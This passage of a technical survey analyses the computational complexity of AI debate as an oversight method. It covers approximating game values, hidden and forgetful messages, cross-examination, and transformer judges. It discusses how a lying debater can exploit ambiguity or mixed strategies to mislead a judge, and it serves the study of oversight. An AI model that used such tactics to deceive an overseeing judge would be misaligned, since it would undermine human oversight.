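Suppose instead that we only need to know whether $v$ is at least $u + 1/k$ or at most $u - 1/k$, for some threshold $u$. With $u = 0.5$ and $k = 20$, the question is whether the first debater wins at least 55% of the time or at most 45%. This is a *promise problem*, which means that the input is promised to satisfy one of the two cases, and an algorithm may answer anything otherwise.

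A yes-or-no problem is in $S_2$P if there is a polynomial-time check $R(x,y,z)$, with $y$ and $z$ of polynomial length, such that

- if the answer for $x$ is yes, some $y$ gives $R(x,y,z)=1$ for every $z$;
- if the answer for $x$ is no, some $z$ gives $R(x,y,z)=0$ for every $y$.

Promise-$S_2$P is the same class for promise problems. In a debate with $R$ as judge, the debater arguing for the correct answer always has a message that beats every message from the other side. The class contains NP, because $y$ can be a proof that $R$ checks while ignoring $z$. It lies inside both $\Sigma_2$P and $\Pi_2$P.

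Approximating the value is hard for promise-$S_2$P. Given any problem in this class, we can use its check $R$ as the judge. The value is then 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, so any estimate with an error below 1/2 determines the answer.

Showing that the approximation problem belongs to the class takes more work, because optimal play may require mixed strategies, in which case neither side has a single unbeatable message. A mixed strategy over exponentially many messages can be too long to use as $y$ or $z$, so a short list of messages has to replace it.

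### Replacing a mixed strategy with a short list

A strategy is *k-uniform* if the player picks uniformly at random from a list of $k$ messages, which may include repeats. In the earlier coin game, the Chooser's optimal strategy is 3-uniform, with the list (left, left, right).

Lipton and Young (1994), in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that short lists are nearly optimal in every zero-sum game, and Althöfer obtained the same result independently. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has $N$ possible messages, a player has a $k$-uniform strategy that guarantees a result within $\varepsilon$ of the value whenever

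$$k \;\ge\; \frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

To prove this, take $k$ slightly above this bound and draw $k$ messages independently from the first debater's optimal mixed strategy. Against any fixed message $b$ from the opponent, the list's average score is the mean of $k$ independent scores, each with expected value at least $v$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average falls short of $v$ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$, which is less than $1/N$. The expected number of opposing messages for which the list falls short by that much is therefore less than 1. Since the number for any given list is a whole number, it must be 0 for at least one list.

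If each debater writes 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, each has $N = 50{,}000^{200} \approx 10^{940}$ possible texts, and $\ln N = 200 \ln 50{,}000 \approx 2{,}164$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Messages in the list | Storage at about 3,120 bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 108,000 | 42 megabytes |
| 0.05 | 433,000 | 169 megabytes |

Doubling the length of the texts doubles $k$, and halving the error quadruples it. Of the two players' options, only the opponent's affect $k$. If the opponent had to choose from a million prepared texts, $\ln N$ would fall to 13.8, and about 2,800 messages would be enough at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

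Such lists also apply to disputes about code in which one side submits a program, the other submits a test input, and the tester wins if the program gives the wrong answer. Lipton and Young model the programs as circuits of size $s$ that answer a yes-or-no question about $n$-bit inputs. If a correct circuit needs a size of at least $27ns$, then for large enough $n$ there is a single list of $9s$ test inputs such that every circuit of size $s$ gives the wrong answer on at least a sixth of them.

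The list theorem completes the proof that approximating the value is in promise-$S_2$P. Fortnow and colleagues define a new game in which each debater submits a list of $s$ messages. The new judge runs the original judge on all $s^2$ pairs and declares the first debater the winner if the average score exceeds $u$. If $v \ge u + 1/k$, the first debater has a list that scores at least $v - 1/(2k)$ against every message, which is more than $u$, so the list wins against every opposing list. If $v \le u - 1/k$, the second debater has a list that wins against every opposing list, by the same argument. The two lists can serve as $y$ and $z$ in the definition of $S_2$P.

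The check runs in polynomial time, but it would take a lot of computation in practice. Telling 55% from 45% with 200-token texts would require about 1.7 million messages in each list, and comparing all pairs would take about $3 \times 10^{12}$ runs of the judge.

The result also shows that a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in $S_2$P with a single exchange, if the value must be at least 2/3 when the claim is true and at most 1/3 when it is false. Games that require mixed strategies for optimal play do not extend this range of problems, but they can be useful to the designer. Suppose the judge has a randomised test for proofs, which accepts some proof with probability above 2/3 if the claim is true and no proof with probability above 1/3 if it is false. (Problems with such a test form the class MA.) A deterministic judge can get the random bits for this test from the debaters.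 The first debater sends a proof and a bit string, the second sends another bit string, and the judge uses the bitwise XOR of the two strings, which has a 1 wherever they differ. If either debater picks its string uniformly at random, the XOR is uniform whatever the other does, so neither can bias the test. This game therefore has the required gap, so every problem in MA is also in $S_2$P.

### Finding the lists

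The list theorem shows that good lists exist but gives no efficient way to find them. Fortnow and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds them in ZPP with an NP oracle. An NP oracle is a subroutine that answers any question in NP in one step. ZPP means the algorithm uses randomness, always stops in polynomial time, and never returns a wrong answer, though it may report failure with small probability.

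The algorithm uses Freund and Schapire's version of *multiplicative weights*, a method for learning to play a repeated game. It assigns a weight to each of the second debater's messages and picks each message with probability proportional to its weight.

1. Give every message of the second debater the same weight.
2. Draw a sample of the second debater's messages according to the current weights. Find a message $a_t$ for the first debater that does as well as possible against the sample.
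3. Multiply the weight of each message $b$ by $\beta^{J(a_t,b)}$, where $\beta$ is a number slightly below 1. Messages that lose to $a_t$ shrink in weight, and the others keep theirs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds. The first debater's list is $a_1,\dots,a_T$. For the second debater's list, repeatedly pick a round at random and draw a message using the weights from that round.
5. Estimate the value from the two lists, and use the oracle to check that no message does much better than this estimate against either list. If the check fails, report failure.

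Suppose first that every $a_t$ is an exact best response. A best response to any mixed strategy earns the first debater at least $v$, so the first debater's average score over the $T$ rounds is at least $v$. Freund and Schapire proved that the second debater's average loss exceeds that of its best fixed message by at most $\varepsilon = 3\sqrt{\ln N/T}$. Every fixed message therefore gives the first debater an average score of at least $v - \varepsilon$ against $a_1,\dots,a_T$, so choosing uniformly from that list is nearly optimal for the first debater. A similar argument shows that the second debater's average strategy limits the first debater's score to at most $v+\varepsilon$. If each $a_t$ is only within $\sigma$ of a best response, the error becomes $\varepsilon + \sigma$.

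For 200-token texts and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives about 7.8 million rounds, before allowing for errors in the responses. The corresponding $\beta$ is about 0.977, so about 30 losses halve the weight of a message.

No computer could store $10^{940}$ weights, so after $t$ rounds the algorithm stores only the list $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The weight of $b$ is $\beta$ raised to the number of times $b$ has lost, which can be computed for any $b$ from this list.

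Drawing a message with the right probability is harder, because that seems to require the sum of all the weights. Fortnow and colleagues instead assign each message a number of lottery tickets proportional to its weight. If $\beta$ were 1/2, then after three rounds a message would have 8 tickets if it had never lost, 4 if it had lost once, 2 if it had lost twice and 1 if it had lost every time. Drawing a ticket uniformly at random then selects each message with probability proportional to its weight. Checking whether a ticket is valid takes polynomial time, so the tickets are like proofs for a problem in NP. Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank showed how to draw such proofs uniformly at random using an NP oracle.

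The algorithm also uses the oracle to find the response in step 2. It uses the oracle to check whether any message has a total score of at least $w$ against the sample, and finds the largest such $w$ by binary search. It then repeatedly halves the set of possible messages until one remains. A sample of polynomial size is enough to estimate the scores of all possible responses accurately at once, by the same argument as in the proof of the list theorem.

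Fortnow and colleagues apply the algorithm to the game of shrinking a circuit, the earlier example of a $\Sigma_2$P problem. If some circuit of a given size computes the same function as the original, the value of the game is 0. The algorithm then returns a list of circuits, most of which are correct on any given input, so taking their majority vote gives a circuit that is correct on all inputs. This circuit has size $O(ns + n\log n)$, where $s$ is the smallest possible size and $n$ is the number of input bits.

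The practical obstacle is the NP oracle. Deciding whether any text would make a judge accept is NP-complete, and real training can only approximate the search for a best response. Randomness is easy to obtain, but whether the algorithm needs it is still an interesting theoretical question. Fortnow and colleagues show that if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle could approximate the value, then some problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle would have no polynomial-size circuits.

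Their proof is by contradiction. EXP$^{\text{NP}}$ and P$^{\text{NP}}$ are the classes of problems solvable with an NP oracle in exponential and polynomial time. If every problem in EXP$^{\text{NP}}$ had polynomial-size circuits, earlier theorems would imply that EXP$^{\text{NP}}$ equals MA, which lies inside $S_2$P. With the deterministic algorithm, $S_2$P would equal P$^{\text{NP}}$. But exponential time solves strictly more problems than polynomial time does with the same oracle. This result is not evidence against a deterministic algorithm, but proving one correct would also prove a strong lower bound on circuit size, and such bounds are notoriously difficult to prove.

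### Multiplicative error

An estimate with a multiplicative error of 5% must lie within 5% of the true value, so it must be 0 if the value is 0 and positive otherwise. Fortnow and colleagues show that this requirement alone makes the problem $\Pi_2$P-hard.

A question of the form "for every $y$, is there a $z$ such that $R(x,y,z)=1$?" can be turned into a game in which one player chooses $y$, the other chooses $z$, and the second player wins if $R(x,y,z)=1$. If the answer is no, the first player can choose a $y$ that beats every $z$, so the second player's chance of winning is 0. If the answer is yes, the second player can choose $z$ uniformly at random and win with probability at least $2^{-|z|}$ against every $y$.

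It follows that no $\Sigma_2$P algorithm can achieve a fixed multiplicative error unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, which most complexity theorists doubt. As an upper bound, a parallel algorithm by Luby and Nisan for a class of linear programs puts the problem in PSPACE. When Fortnow and colleagues wrote, it was still open whether the problem lies in the polynomial hierarchy.

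In a debate with 200-token texts, the hard cases involve distinguishing a winning chance of 0 from one of $10^{-940}$. An additive estimate is enough for small but realistic probabilities. For example, an error just under 0.0005 is small enough to tell whether a debater wins 0.1% or 0.2% of the time, although the list theorem would then require more than 4 billion messages.

### Neural judges and graded scores

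All these results apply to a neural judge that is part of the input. Each hardness proof constructs a small payoff circuit, which the gate-by-gate translation turns into a network. For the exact value, the network must output −1, 0 and 1, or 0, 1/2 and 1 after rescaling. The earlier caveat about judges with a fixed number of layers applies to these proofs too. Among the algorithms, writing out the payoff table or comparing two lists only requires running the judge, but the questions to the NP oracle include a circuit that simulates the judge, so the solver needs its weights.

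Hardness also carries over from yes-or-no verdicts to graded scores, since 0 and 1 are possible scores. The upper bounds need small adjustments, because the error in Lipton and Young's general theorem is $\varepsilon$ times the range, the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. If the judge returns a probability $s$ and the payoff is $2s-1$, the range is 2. Guaranteeing a payoff within 0.05 of the value then takes four times as many messages as with a range of 1, or about 1.7 million for 200-token texts. If the judge's probabilities always stay between 0.4 and 0.6 and are used directly as payoffs, about 17,000 messages are enough for an error of 0.05, but that error is a quarter of the range. Unbounded payoffs such as log-odds are riskier, because one extreme verdict can widen the range, and the number of messages needed grows with the square of the range.

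The lottery in the multiplicative weights algorithm also needs a whole number of tickets for each message, but with graded scores the exponent of $\beta$ is a sum of fractions. Rounding each score to the nearest hundredth fixes this, because the algorithm can then count losses in hundredths. The rounding changes the value of the game by at most 0.005.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Developers may want to reward debaters for more than winning, and the payoffs then may not sum to zero. The results for zero-sum games still apply if, for example, the only addition is a penalty on each debater for the length of its own text. Adding the opponent's penalty to each debater's payoff makes the sum constant again without changing anyone's best responses, because neither debater controls the length of the other's text. But if both debaters receive a bonus that depends on the pair of texts, for instance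 for an exchange that the judge finds informative, no such adjustment works in general.

Such a game need not have a value, so the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Schoenebeck and Vadhan determine how hard it is to check and find equilibria in two-player circuit games with payoffs between 0 and 1.

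| Task | Exact equilibrium | Approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given pair of strategies | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether an equilibrium in pure strategies exists | $\Sigma_2$P-complete | $\Sigma_2$P-complete |
| Find an equilibrium, possibly mixed | EXP-hard; possible in nondeterministic exponential time | $S_2$P-hard; possible in nondeterministic polynomial time with an NP oracle |

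A problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof, which here is a profitable deviation. Checking whether a choice is optimal is hard even with one player, who can either take a payoff of 0 or submit a text and receive the judge's verdict as the payoff. Taking 0 is optimal only if no text makes the judge accept.

The result on pure strategies holds even for zero-sum games, so it applies to ordinary debate. Schoenebeck and Vadhan start with a judge and give each debater the option of passing. If exactly one debater passes, the first debater wins, and if both pass, the second wins. When the first debater has an unbeatable text, submitting it gives an equilibrium. Otherwise, whichever side is losing can switch to a winning move, so no pair of moves is stable. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is therefore $\Sigma_2$P-complete, and allowing any approximation error below 1 doesn't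 make it easier.

Zero-sum games are a special case of general games, so their lower bounds for finding an equilibrium still apply. The upper bounds are weaker than for zero-sum games, because the proof for multiplicative weights relied on one debater's gain being the other's loss. Lipton and co-authors proved in 2003 that general games still have approximate equilibria in which each player randomizes over a short list of strategies, so a nondeterministic algorithm can guess one and check it. The exact complexity lies somewhere between the two bounds. General games seem harder than zero-sum ones even with the full payoff table as input. Finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is then complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, and no efficient algorithm for it is known.

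Ahunbay and colleagues study a weaker requirement than equilibrium, that no player plays a strictly worst reply. This leads to an NP-complete problem for many players but is trivial to satisfy with two debaters. Each debater has at most one strictly worst reply to each of the opponent's $N$ texts, so at most $2N$ of the $N^2$ pairs of texts violate the requirement, and a random pair almost certainly satisfies it. A debate that satisfies it can still be poor, because the requirement rules out at most one of the $10^{940}$ possible replies to each text.

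The result is more relevant to a panel of many agents that each choose from a few options. Ahunbay and colleagues find a sharp threshold when only some of the agents have to avoid their worst option. With four options each, a randomised algorithm can efficiently find choices for which at least three quarters of the agents avoid it, because an agent choosing at random does so with probability at least 3/4. Requiring any larger fraction makes the problem NP-hard.

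## Alternating and hidden messages: PSPACE, EXP and NEXP

Most debates last longer than a single simultaneous exchange, and each debater sees at least some of the earlier messages. Changing which messages each debater sees can completely change the value of the game, even with the same judge.

Consider a judge that reads three bits and accepts if

$$(x \text{ or } y)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not } y \text{ or } z)\ \text{ and }\ (y \text{ or not } z).$$

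A proposer, who wants the judge to accept, chooses $x$ and $z$, and an opponent, who wants it to reject, chooses $y$. The proposer should set $x=1$, which satisfies the first bracket and does not affect the other two. Those two are both satisfied exactly when $y=z$, so the proposer is trying to match $z$ to the opponent's $y$.

| Order of moves | Best play | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer sees $y$ before choosing $z$ | The proposer copies $y$ | 1 |
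| Both choose at the same time | Each picks a random bit | 1/2 |
| The opponent sees $z$ before choosing $y$ | The opponent picks the other bit | 0 |

The game's value also depends on what the proposer remembers. Suppose the proposer sees $y$ when it writes $x$ but has forgotten $y$ by the time it writes $z$. If it can still read $x$, it can record $y$ in $x$ by setting $x$ to the opposite of $y$, and then set $z$ to the opposite of $x$. The judge then always accepts. If the proposer has forgotten $x$ too, the value drops to 1/2.

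### A classification by what the players see and remember

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, define a general framework for such games, called *polynomially definable game systems*. One player claims that the answer to a question is yes, and the other that it is no. Both have unlimited computing power. They send all their messages to a polynomial-time referee, who decides what to pass on to the other side and names a winner. The referee may toss coins, which count as moves by chance. A game has polynomially many moves, each of polynomial length, and the players may use mixed strategies.

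The framework has two standards for deciding a problem. In the *exact model*, the yes-side's chance of winning under optimal play must be at least 1/2 if the answer is yes and below 1/2 if it is no. In the *approximate model*, that chance must be at least 2/3 if the answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no. Only the approximate model guarantees a gap large enough to detect by running the game a few times.

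The table below gives Feigenbaum's classification, which includes results that Feige and Kilian proved in 1997. In the table, a *round* is a message from the referee to each player and a reply from each, except in the top row, where the players take turns adding to a public transcript.

| What the players see and remember | Exact model | Approximate model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, polynomially many turns | PSPACE | PSPACE |
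| Hidden messages, perfect recall, one round | EXP | PSPACE |
| Hidden messages, perfect recall, polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |
| Only the yes-side has imperfect recall | NEXP | NEXP |
| Only the no-side has imperfect recall | coNEXP | coNEXP |

coNEXP contains the complements of NEXP problems, so every "no" answer has a proof checkable in exponential time. In the last two rows, the player with the better memory may have either perfect recall or perfect information.

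### Public transcripts and PSPACE

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in 1981 that games with perfect information decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Half of the proof is an algorithm that computes the value of any such game using little memory. At each position, it tries every possible next message in turn, computes the value of the resulting position in the same way, and keeps the best result so far for the player whose turn it is. At any time it stores one partial transcript, one running best for each move in it, and whatever the judge needs to run. In the six-pixel MNIST game, it would go through about $10^{13}$ plays while storing six pixels and six scores.

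The other half shows that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. The formula game from the background section is one proof, but a second proof is more like a real debate because the two sides argue about a computation. Suppose the complete state of a machine fits into 100 bits. The machine has at most $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, states, so if it ever stops, it stops within that many steps. One debater claims that the machine accepts, and the other disagrees.

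1. The claimant writes down the machine's state halfway through the disputed stretch of computation.
2. The opponent chooses which half to dispute.
3. After 100 rounds of this, the disputed stretch is a single step, which the judge checks.

If the claim is true, the claimant can give the true state every time, and both halves are then correct. If it is false, at least one half is wrong whatever the claimant writes, and the opponent can choose that half. The value is therefore exactly 1 or 0, so the exact and approximate models agree here. For the same reason, estimating the value of a turn-taking debate to within any error below 1/2 is PSPACE-hard when the judge is part of the input.

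The debate game of Irving and colleagues belongs in this row. They proved that it can decide every problem in PSPACE, and the algorithm above shows that it can't decide any others.

However, reaching PSPACE requires the number of turns to grow with the length of the question. With a fixed number of turns, debate reaches only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. One message gives NP, two give $\Sigma_2$P, and $k$ messages give $\Sigma_k$P, whose problems ask whether there is a $y_1$ such that for all $y_2$ there is a $y_3$, and so on up to $y_k$. Longer messages can partly make up for fewer turns. If the claimant writes down 1,023 intermediate states per message instead of one, it cuts the stretch of computation into 1,024 pieces and needs 10 rounds instead of 100. Each of its messages is then about 13 kilobytes. But with any fixed number of rounds, the length of these messages grows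 exponentially with the machine's memory.

#### Simultaneous messages that become public

If both debaters write at once in each round, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, computing the exact value of the game is EXP-hard, because it is EXP-hard even with one round. Approximating the value takes only polynomial memory.

A modified version of the algorithm above shows this. At each round, it tries every short list of messages for one debater, instead of every single message, and finds the opponent's best reply to a random choice from each list. By Lipton and Young's theorem, the best list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal mixed strategy for that round. The total error over $T$ rounds is at most $T\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ must shrink as the debate gets longer, but the lists still have polynomial length. For ten rounds of 200-token texts and a total error of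 0.05, each list would need about 43 million messages. Hiding messages for a single round therefore does not take approximate debate beyond PSPACE.

#### Replacing the opponent with chance

A game with perfect information can be just as powerful when one of the players moves at random. In Papadimitriou's *games against nature*, the yes-side plays against coin tosses and can win with probability at least 1/2 if its claim is true, but only with a lower probability if it is false. These games also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Babai and Moran's *Arthur–Merlin games* are the same, except that the probability must be at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, together with Shamir, proved that with polynomially many rounds these games can still decide every problem in PSPACE.

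The gap is surprising because the debate about a machine's computation works very badly with a random opponent. A liar can confine its error to a single step, and an opponent who chooses halves by coin toss reaches that step with probability $2^{-100}$. The proof instead uses *arithmetization*, which turns the claim into one about polynomials over a finite field. Two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most 100 agree at no more than 100 points. If the field has at least a million elements, checking a random point therefore exposes a false polynomial with probability at least 99.99%.

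Feigenbaum uses this result to show how hard such games are to approximate. She considers formulas in which a player chooses the values of some variables and coin tosses determine the rest. For any $\varepsilon < 1$, every problem in PSPACE reduces to such a formula with $n$ variables, which the player can satisfy with certainty if the answer is yes, but only with probability below $2^{-n^{\varepsilon}}$ if it is no.

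In principle, one prover answering random questions can do as much as two debaters. But arithmetization needs an exact formula for what the judge checks, and nobody has such a formula for an argument in ordinary prose. It also needs access to the judge's inner workings, which is missing when one can only query the judge. Debate needs neither, because a competing debater can point to the mistake.

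These games still characterize PSPACE under many other changes to the rules, including limiting the referee to reading only a few bits of the transcript, which the next section covers. Feigenbaum observes that no class of games with imperfect information matches a complexity class this robustly.

### Messages that stay hidden

If the referee questions each debater in private, so that neither ever sees the other's questions or answers, working backwards from the last move no longer gives the game's value, even though both debaters have perfect recall.

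Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found a way around this in the 1990s. Their method assigns a weight to every *sequence*, meaning one possible history of what the player has seen and sent, instead of a probability to every complete plan. The weight is the product of the player's probabilities of choosing each message it sent in that history. Wherever the player has to move, the weights of the possible continuations must add up to the weight of its history so far. This condition makes sense only with perfect recall, because otherwise different histories could lead to the same decision.

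The expected payoff is linear in each player's weights, so linear programming finds the value in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. The tree is exponentially large, so the calculation takes exponential time. This is still far less work than listing plans, since the second debater in the four-pixel MNIST game has about $10^{48{,}440}$ plans but only about 490 million sequences.

EXP is therefore an upper limit for games with perfect recall. In the exact model, a single exchange reaches this limit, but only through differences in value far too small to measure. Feige and Kilian proved that polynomially many rounds of private questions reach it with a measurable gap. Their proof is also based on arithmetization, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* explains. In the gate-checking game for the exact value, a liar can spread its errors so thinly that no check lowers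 its payoff much. Encoding the computation with polynomials lets the referee detect even a small error at most of the points it might check.

So no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the value of every such game to within, say, 0.1. This result needs no unproved assumption, unlike the same claim about debates on a public transcript.

#### One private question each

With a single round of private questions, the approximate model gives PSPACE. That is less than EXP but more than the simultaneous exchange of the previous section, whose approximate value is complete for promise-$S_2$P. Private questions add this power because they turn a debater's strategy from a single text into a function that specifies a text for every question the referee might ask.

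The three-bit example shows this on a small scale. The proposer has four pure strategies if it chooses $x$ and $z$ without seeing anything, and sixteen if it sees $y$ first, since it can then choose any of the four pairs for each value of $y$.

The argument with short lists fails for longer texts. Suppose the questions are 20 tokens long and the answers 200, with a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about $10^{94}$ questions, and a strategy is a table with one entry per question. The list theorem would require about $4 \times 10^{99}$ of these tables for an error of 0.05. Even one table is too long to be the short message in the definition of $S_2$P.

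A function also gives the referee much more to examine. For instance, if the questions are partial transcripts of a long debate and the answers are next moves, then a strategy for the one-round game is a complete plan for the long debate. This helps explain how a one-round game can be as powerful as a game with many rounds.

Proving the upper bound requires an algorithm that finds good strategies without writing down the tables. Feige and Kilian's algorithm guesses the entries of a table and reads each one only once. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) instead uses a multiplicative weights algorithm, which updates a separate probability distribution for every question in parallel. A computer with polynomial memory can simulate this algorithm even though the tables are exponentially large.

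Less is known about games with between one round and polynomially many. Gutoski counts the referee's questions and the players' answers as separate turns, so one round is two turns. When he wrote, the complexity of games with any fixed number of turns, three or more, was an open problem.

### Players that forget

Forgetting can make a player more useful to a referee. The tiling problem from the background section is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill an $N$ by $N$ square so that all edges match, once the first tile is fixed. If $N = 2^{100}$, the square has about $10^{60}$ cells, too many to write out in a transcript. But a proposer who claims to know a tiling can answer questions about single cells.

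Suppose the opponent names two neighbouring cells, and the referee asks the proposer about one and then the other. A proposer that remembers its first answer can pick any tile that fits next to it, so passing the check does not show that a valid tiling exists. But if the proposer has forgotten the first question and answer, and cannot tell which question comes first, its second answer can depend only on the second cell. Its pure strategies are then tables that assign one tile to every cell. If a valid tiling exists, the proposer can answer from it and always pass. If none exists, every table has an error somewhere, and an opponent who knows the table can point to it.

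*Dependency quantified Boolean formulas* express the same idea in logic. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, describe them as generalising ordinary quantified formulas to several agents who are on the same side but have different information. In the tiling game, such a formula would require that, for all cells $y_1$ and $y_2$, there are a tile $z_1$ that depends only on $y_1$ and a tile $z_2$ that depends only on $y_2$. Deciding whether these formulas are true is NEXP-complete, whereas for ordinary quantified formulas it is PSPACE-complete.

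In the tiling game, the proposer might play a mixed strategy, choosing at random among many faulty tables, each with its error in a different place. An opponent who doesn't know which table the proposer chose would almost never find the error, and the gap would disappear. Interactive proofs with several cooperating provers solve this problem. As Gutoski recounts, separating the provers so that they can't communicate raises the power of these proofs from PSPACE to NEXP, even with two provers and one question to each. This result includes the gap. A single player who forgets one conversation before the next can play both provers.

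Kilian and Rubinfeld studied this replacement in *Interactive Proofs with Space Bounded Provers*. They found that a single prover can cheat no more than several provers can if the protocol erases all but a fixed polynomial amount of the prover's memory between rounds. Any protocol for several provers that need only polynomial memory can therefore become a protocol for one. This memory limit is restrictive, since an honest prover in the tiling game may have to know a table with $10^{60}$ entries.

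If only the yes-side forgets, deciding the game is in NEXP. The opponent has perfect recall and therefore only exponentially many sequences, so some optimal mixed strategy for the yes-side uses at most exponentially many tables. A nondeterministic algorithm can guess these tables and their probabilities, then compute the opponent's best response in exponential time. If only the no-side forgets, the same argument puts the problem in coNEXP.

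If both sides forget, the class is larger but less precisely known. Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that it contains EXP$^{\text{NP}}$ and lies within the second level of the exponential hierarchy, the exponential-time counterpart of the polynomial hierarchy.

Hammond and Adam-Day's protocols with private channels can use separated provers in the same way. The players also need not be strictly allies or rivals. In *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, Chen, McCauley and Singh pay each prover separately, so a second prover can earn money both by confirming a correct answer and by exposing a wrong one. If every relevant deviation costs a prover at least an inverse polynomial amount, these protocols decide exactly P$^{\text{NEXP}}$, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a NEXP oracle. Every prover has perfect recall, so protocols can go beyond EXP without players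 that forget.

### Cross-examination

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) proposed a form of debate that uses forgetting. Their human debaters kept running into a problem with ambiguity. A liar could make a vague claim and later give it whichever meaning suited the current argument. In one example, a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The liar says that there are three up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10, counting 5 twice. Whichever half the honest debater attacks, the liar can choose a meaning of "between" that makes it true.

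*Cross-examination* forces the liar to choose a meaning earlier. Instead of making an argument, a debater may ask a copy of whoever wrote an earlier statement a question of up to 200 characters. The copy is taken just after the statement was written, so it doesn't know what happened later. The questioner can ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the claim of two primes is false. If the copy says that the range includes 5, the two halves overlap and no longer support the total. With language models, making such a copy only requires cutting the context just after the statement.

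Barnes and Christiano connect ambiguity to the limit at PSPACE. The halving debate requires the claimant to write down the machine's complete state, which is impossible if the state is exponentially long. Any description short enough for the judge leaves many possible states open. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask fresh copies of the liar about single bits of the state. For each bit, a copy gives one of the two answers at least half the time, so asking ten copies produces that answer at least once with probability at least 99.9%. The most common answers together form a table of the whole computation. If the liar's conclusion is false, the table contains an error, and the honest debater can lead the judge to it.

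This argument covers EXP because it concerns a deterministic machine that runs for exponential time. Barnes and Christiano refer to a separate proof for NEXP, and the tiling game shows how that step works. The proposer's most common answers define one fixed table, and the opponent points to an error in it.

It is less clear that cross-examination matches the NEXP row of the classification. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) sorts proposals for training AI systems, including debate with cross-examination, by the complexity class each can reach under optimal play. Hubinger notes that the proofs give only lower bounds, and there is good reason to doubt that NEXP is also the upper bound. Either debater can argue for yes, and either can cross-examine the other, so swapping their roles turns a protocol for any problem into one for its complement. Debate with cross-examination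 should therefore reach coNEXP as well. It could then equal NEXP only if NEXP and coNEXP were the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt. In the classification, cross-examination most closely matches the case in which both sides forget.

The copies also randomise differently. In Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor's framework, a player picks one complete plan at random before the game and follows it throughout, whereas copies of a language model normally sample their answers independently. By Kuhn's theorem, the two methods are equivalent for players with perfect recall, but forgetful players can do worse by sampling independently.

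For example, suppose two copies of a debater each say 0 or 1, and an opponent guesses a bit without hearing them. The debater wins if its copies agree and the guess is wrong. If the copies share a coin toss, they always agree and win half of the time. If they toss separate coins, they win only a quarter of the time, and no other choice of independent probabilities guarantees more. However the opponent randomizes its guess, some pair of fixed answers wins at least half of the time. Without shared randomness, the debater can therefore guarantee at most a 1/4 chance of winning, while the opponent can only guarantee that this chance is no more than 1/2. Because these two numbers differ, the game has no value and no equilibrium.

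Barnes and Christiano suspect that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium either, which they worry could make training unstable. Their argument still shows that every lying strategy has a winning reply, so no equilibrium could reward a lie. But the honest debater must know how its opponent's copies would answer, because its reply depends on those answers. The minimax theorem would normally turn such replies into one strategy that works against every liar, but it does not apply here.

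If all copies of a debater received the same random seed, they would share a coin again and the minimax theorem would apply. The problem from the tiling game would also return, because a liar could use the seed to choose among many faulty tables. Simply pointing to an error would then fail, and the protocol would need the encodings used for separated provers.

Barnes and Christiano justify the assumption about the opponent's answers by making the two debaters copies of the same model, so each knows what the other knows. The honest debater must also answer consistently. If its copies give a wrong answer 1% of the time, an opponent that asks the same question ten times has nearly a 10% chance of getting a contradiction to show the judge.

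## Shallow judges and judges fixed after training

The hardness results so far allow the judge to be any polynomial-time machine, or any network that gets deeper as the problem grows. A deployed judge has a fixed number of layers, and its weights stop changing when training ends. Fixing the depth matters surprisingly little when the debaters take turns, but its effect on a simultaneous exchange is only partly understood. Fixing the weights changes what we can conclude about the judge from a hardness result.

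### What a transformer computes in one pass

A transformer processes all its tokens in parallel, one layer at a time. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called *attention*, and a small network then transforms the result. A longer text makes each layer wider but adds no layers. The natural comparison is therefore with circuits whose size grows polynomially with the input while their depth stays constant. Two classes of problems are relevant:

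- *AC⁰* contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- *TC⁰* also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority. TC⁰ lies inside P, and most theorists think it is much smaller, but nobody has proved that the two differ.

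A transformer's complexity class depends on its numerical precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known bounds for transformers that give a verdict in a single pass. If each number has a constant number of bits, the transformer stays within AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, it stays within TC⁰. The proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit and stack the layers. They need majority gates to average many numbers at once. The bounds are essentially tight if the number of values stored for each token can grow polynomially with the length of the text.

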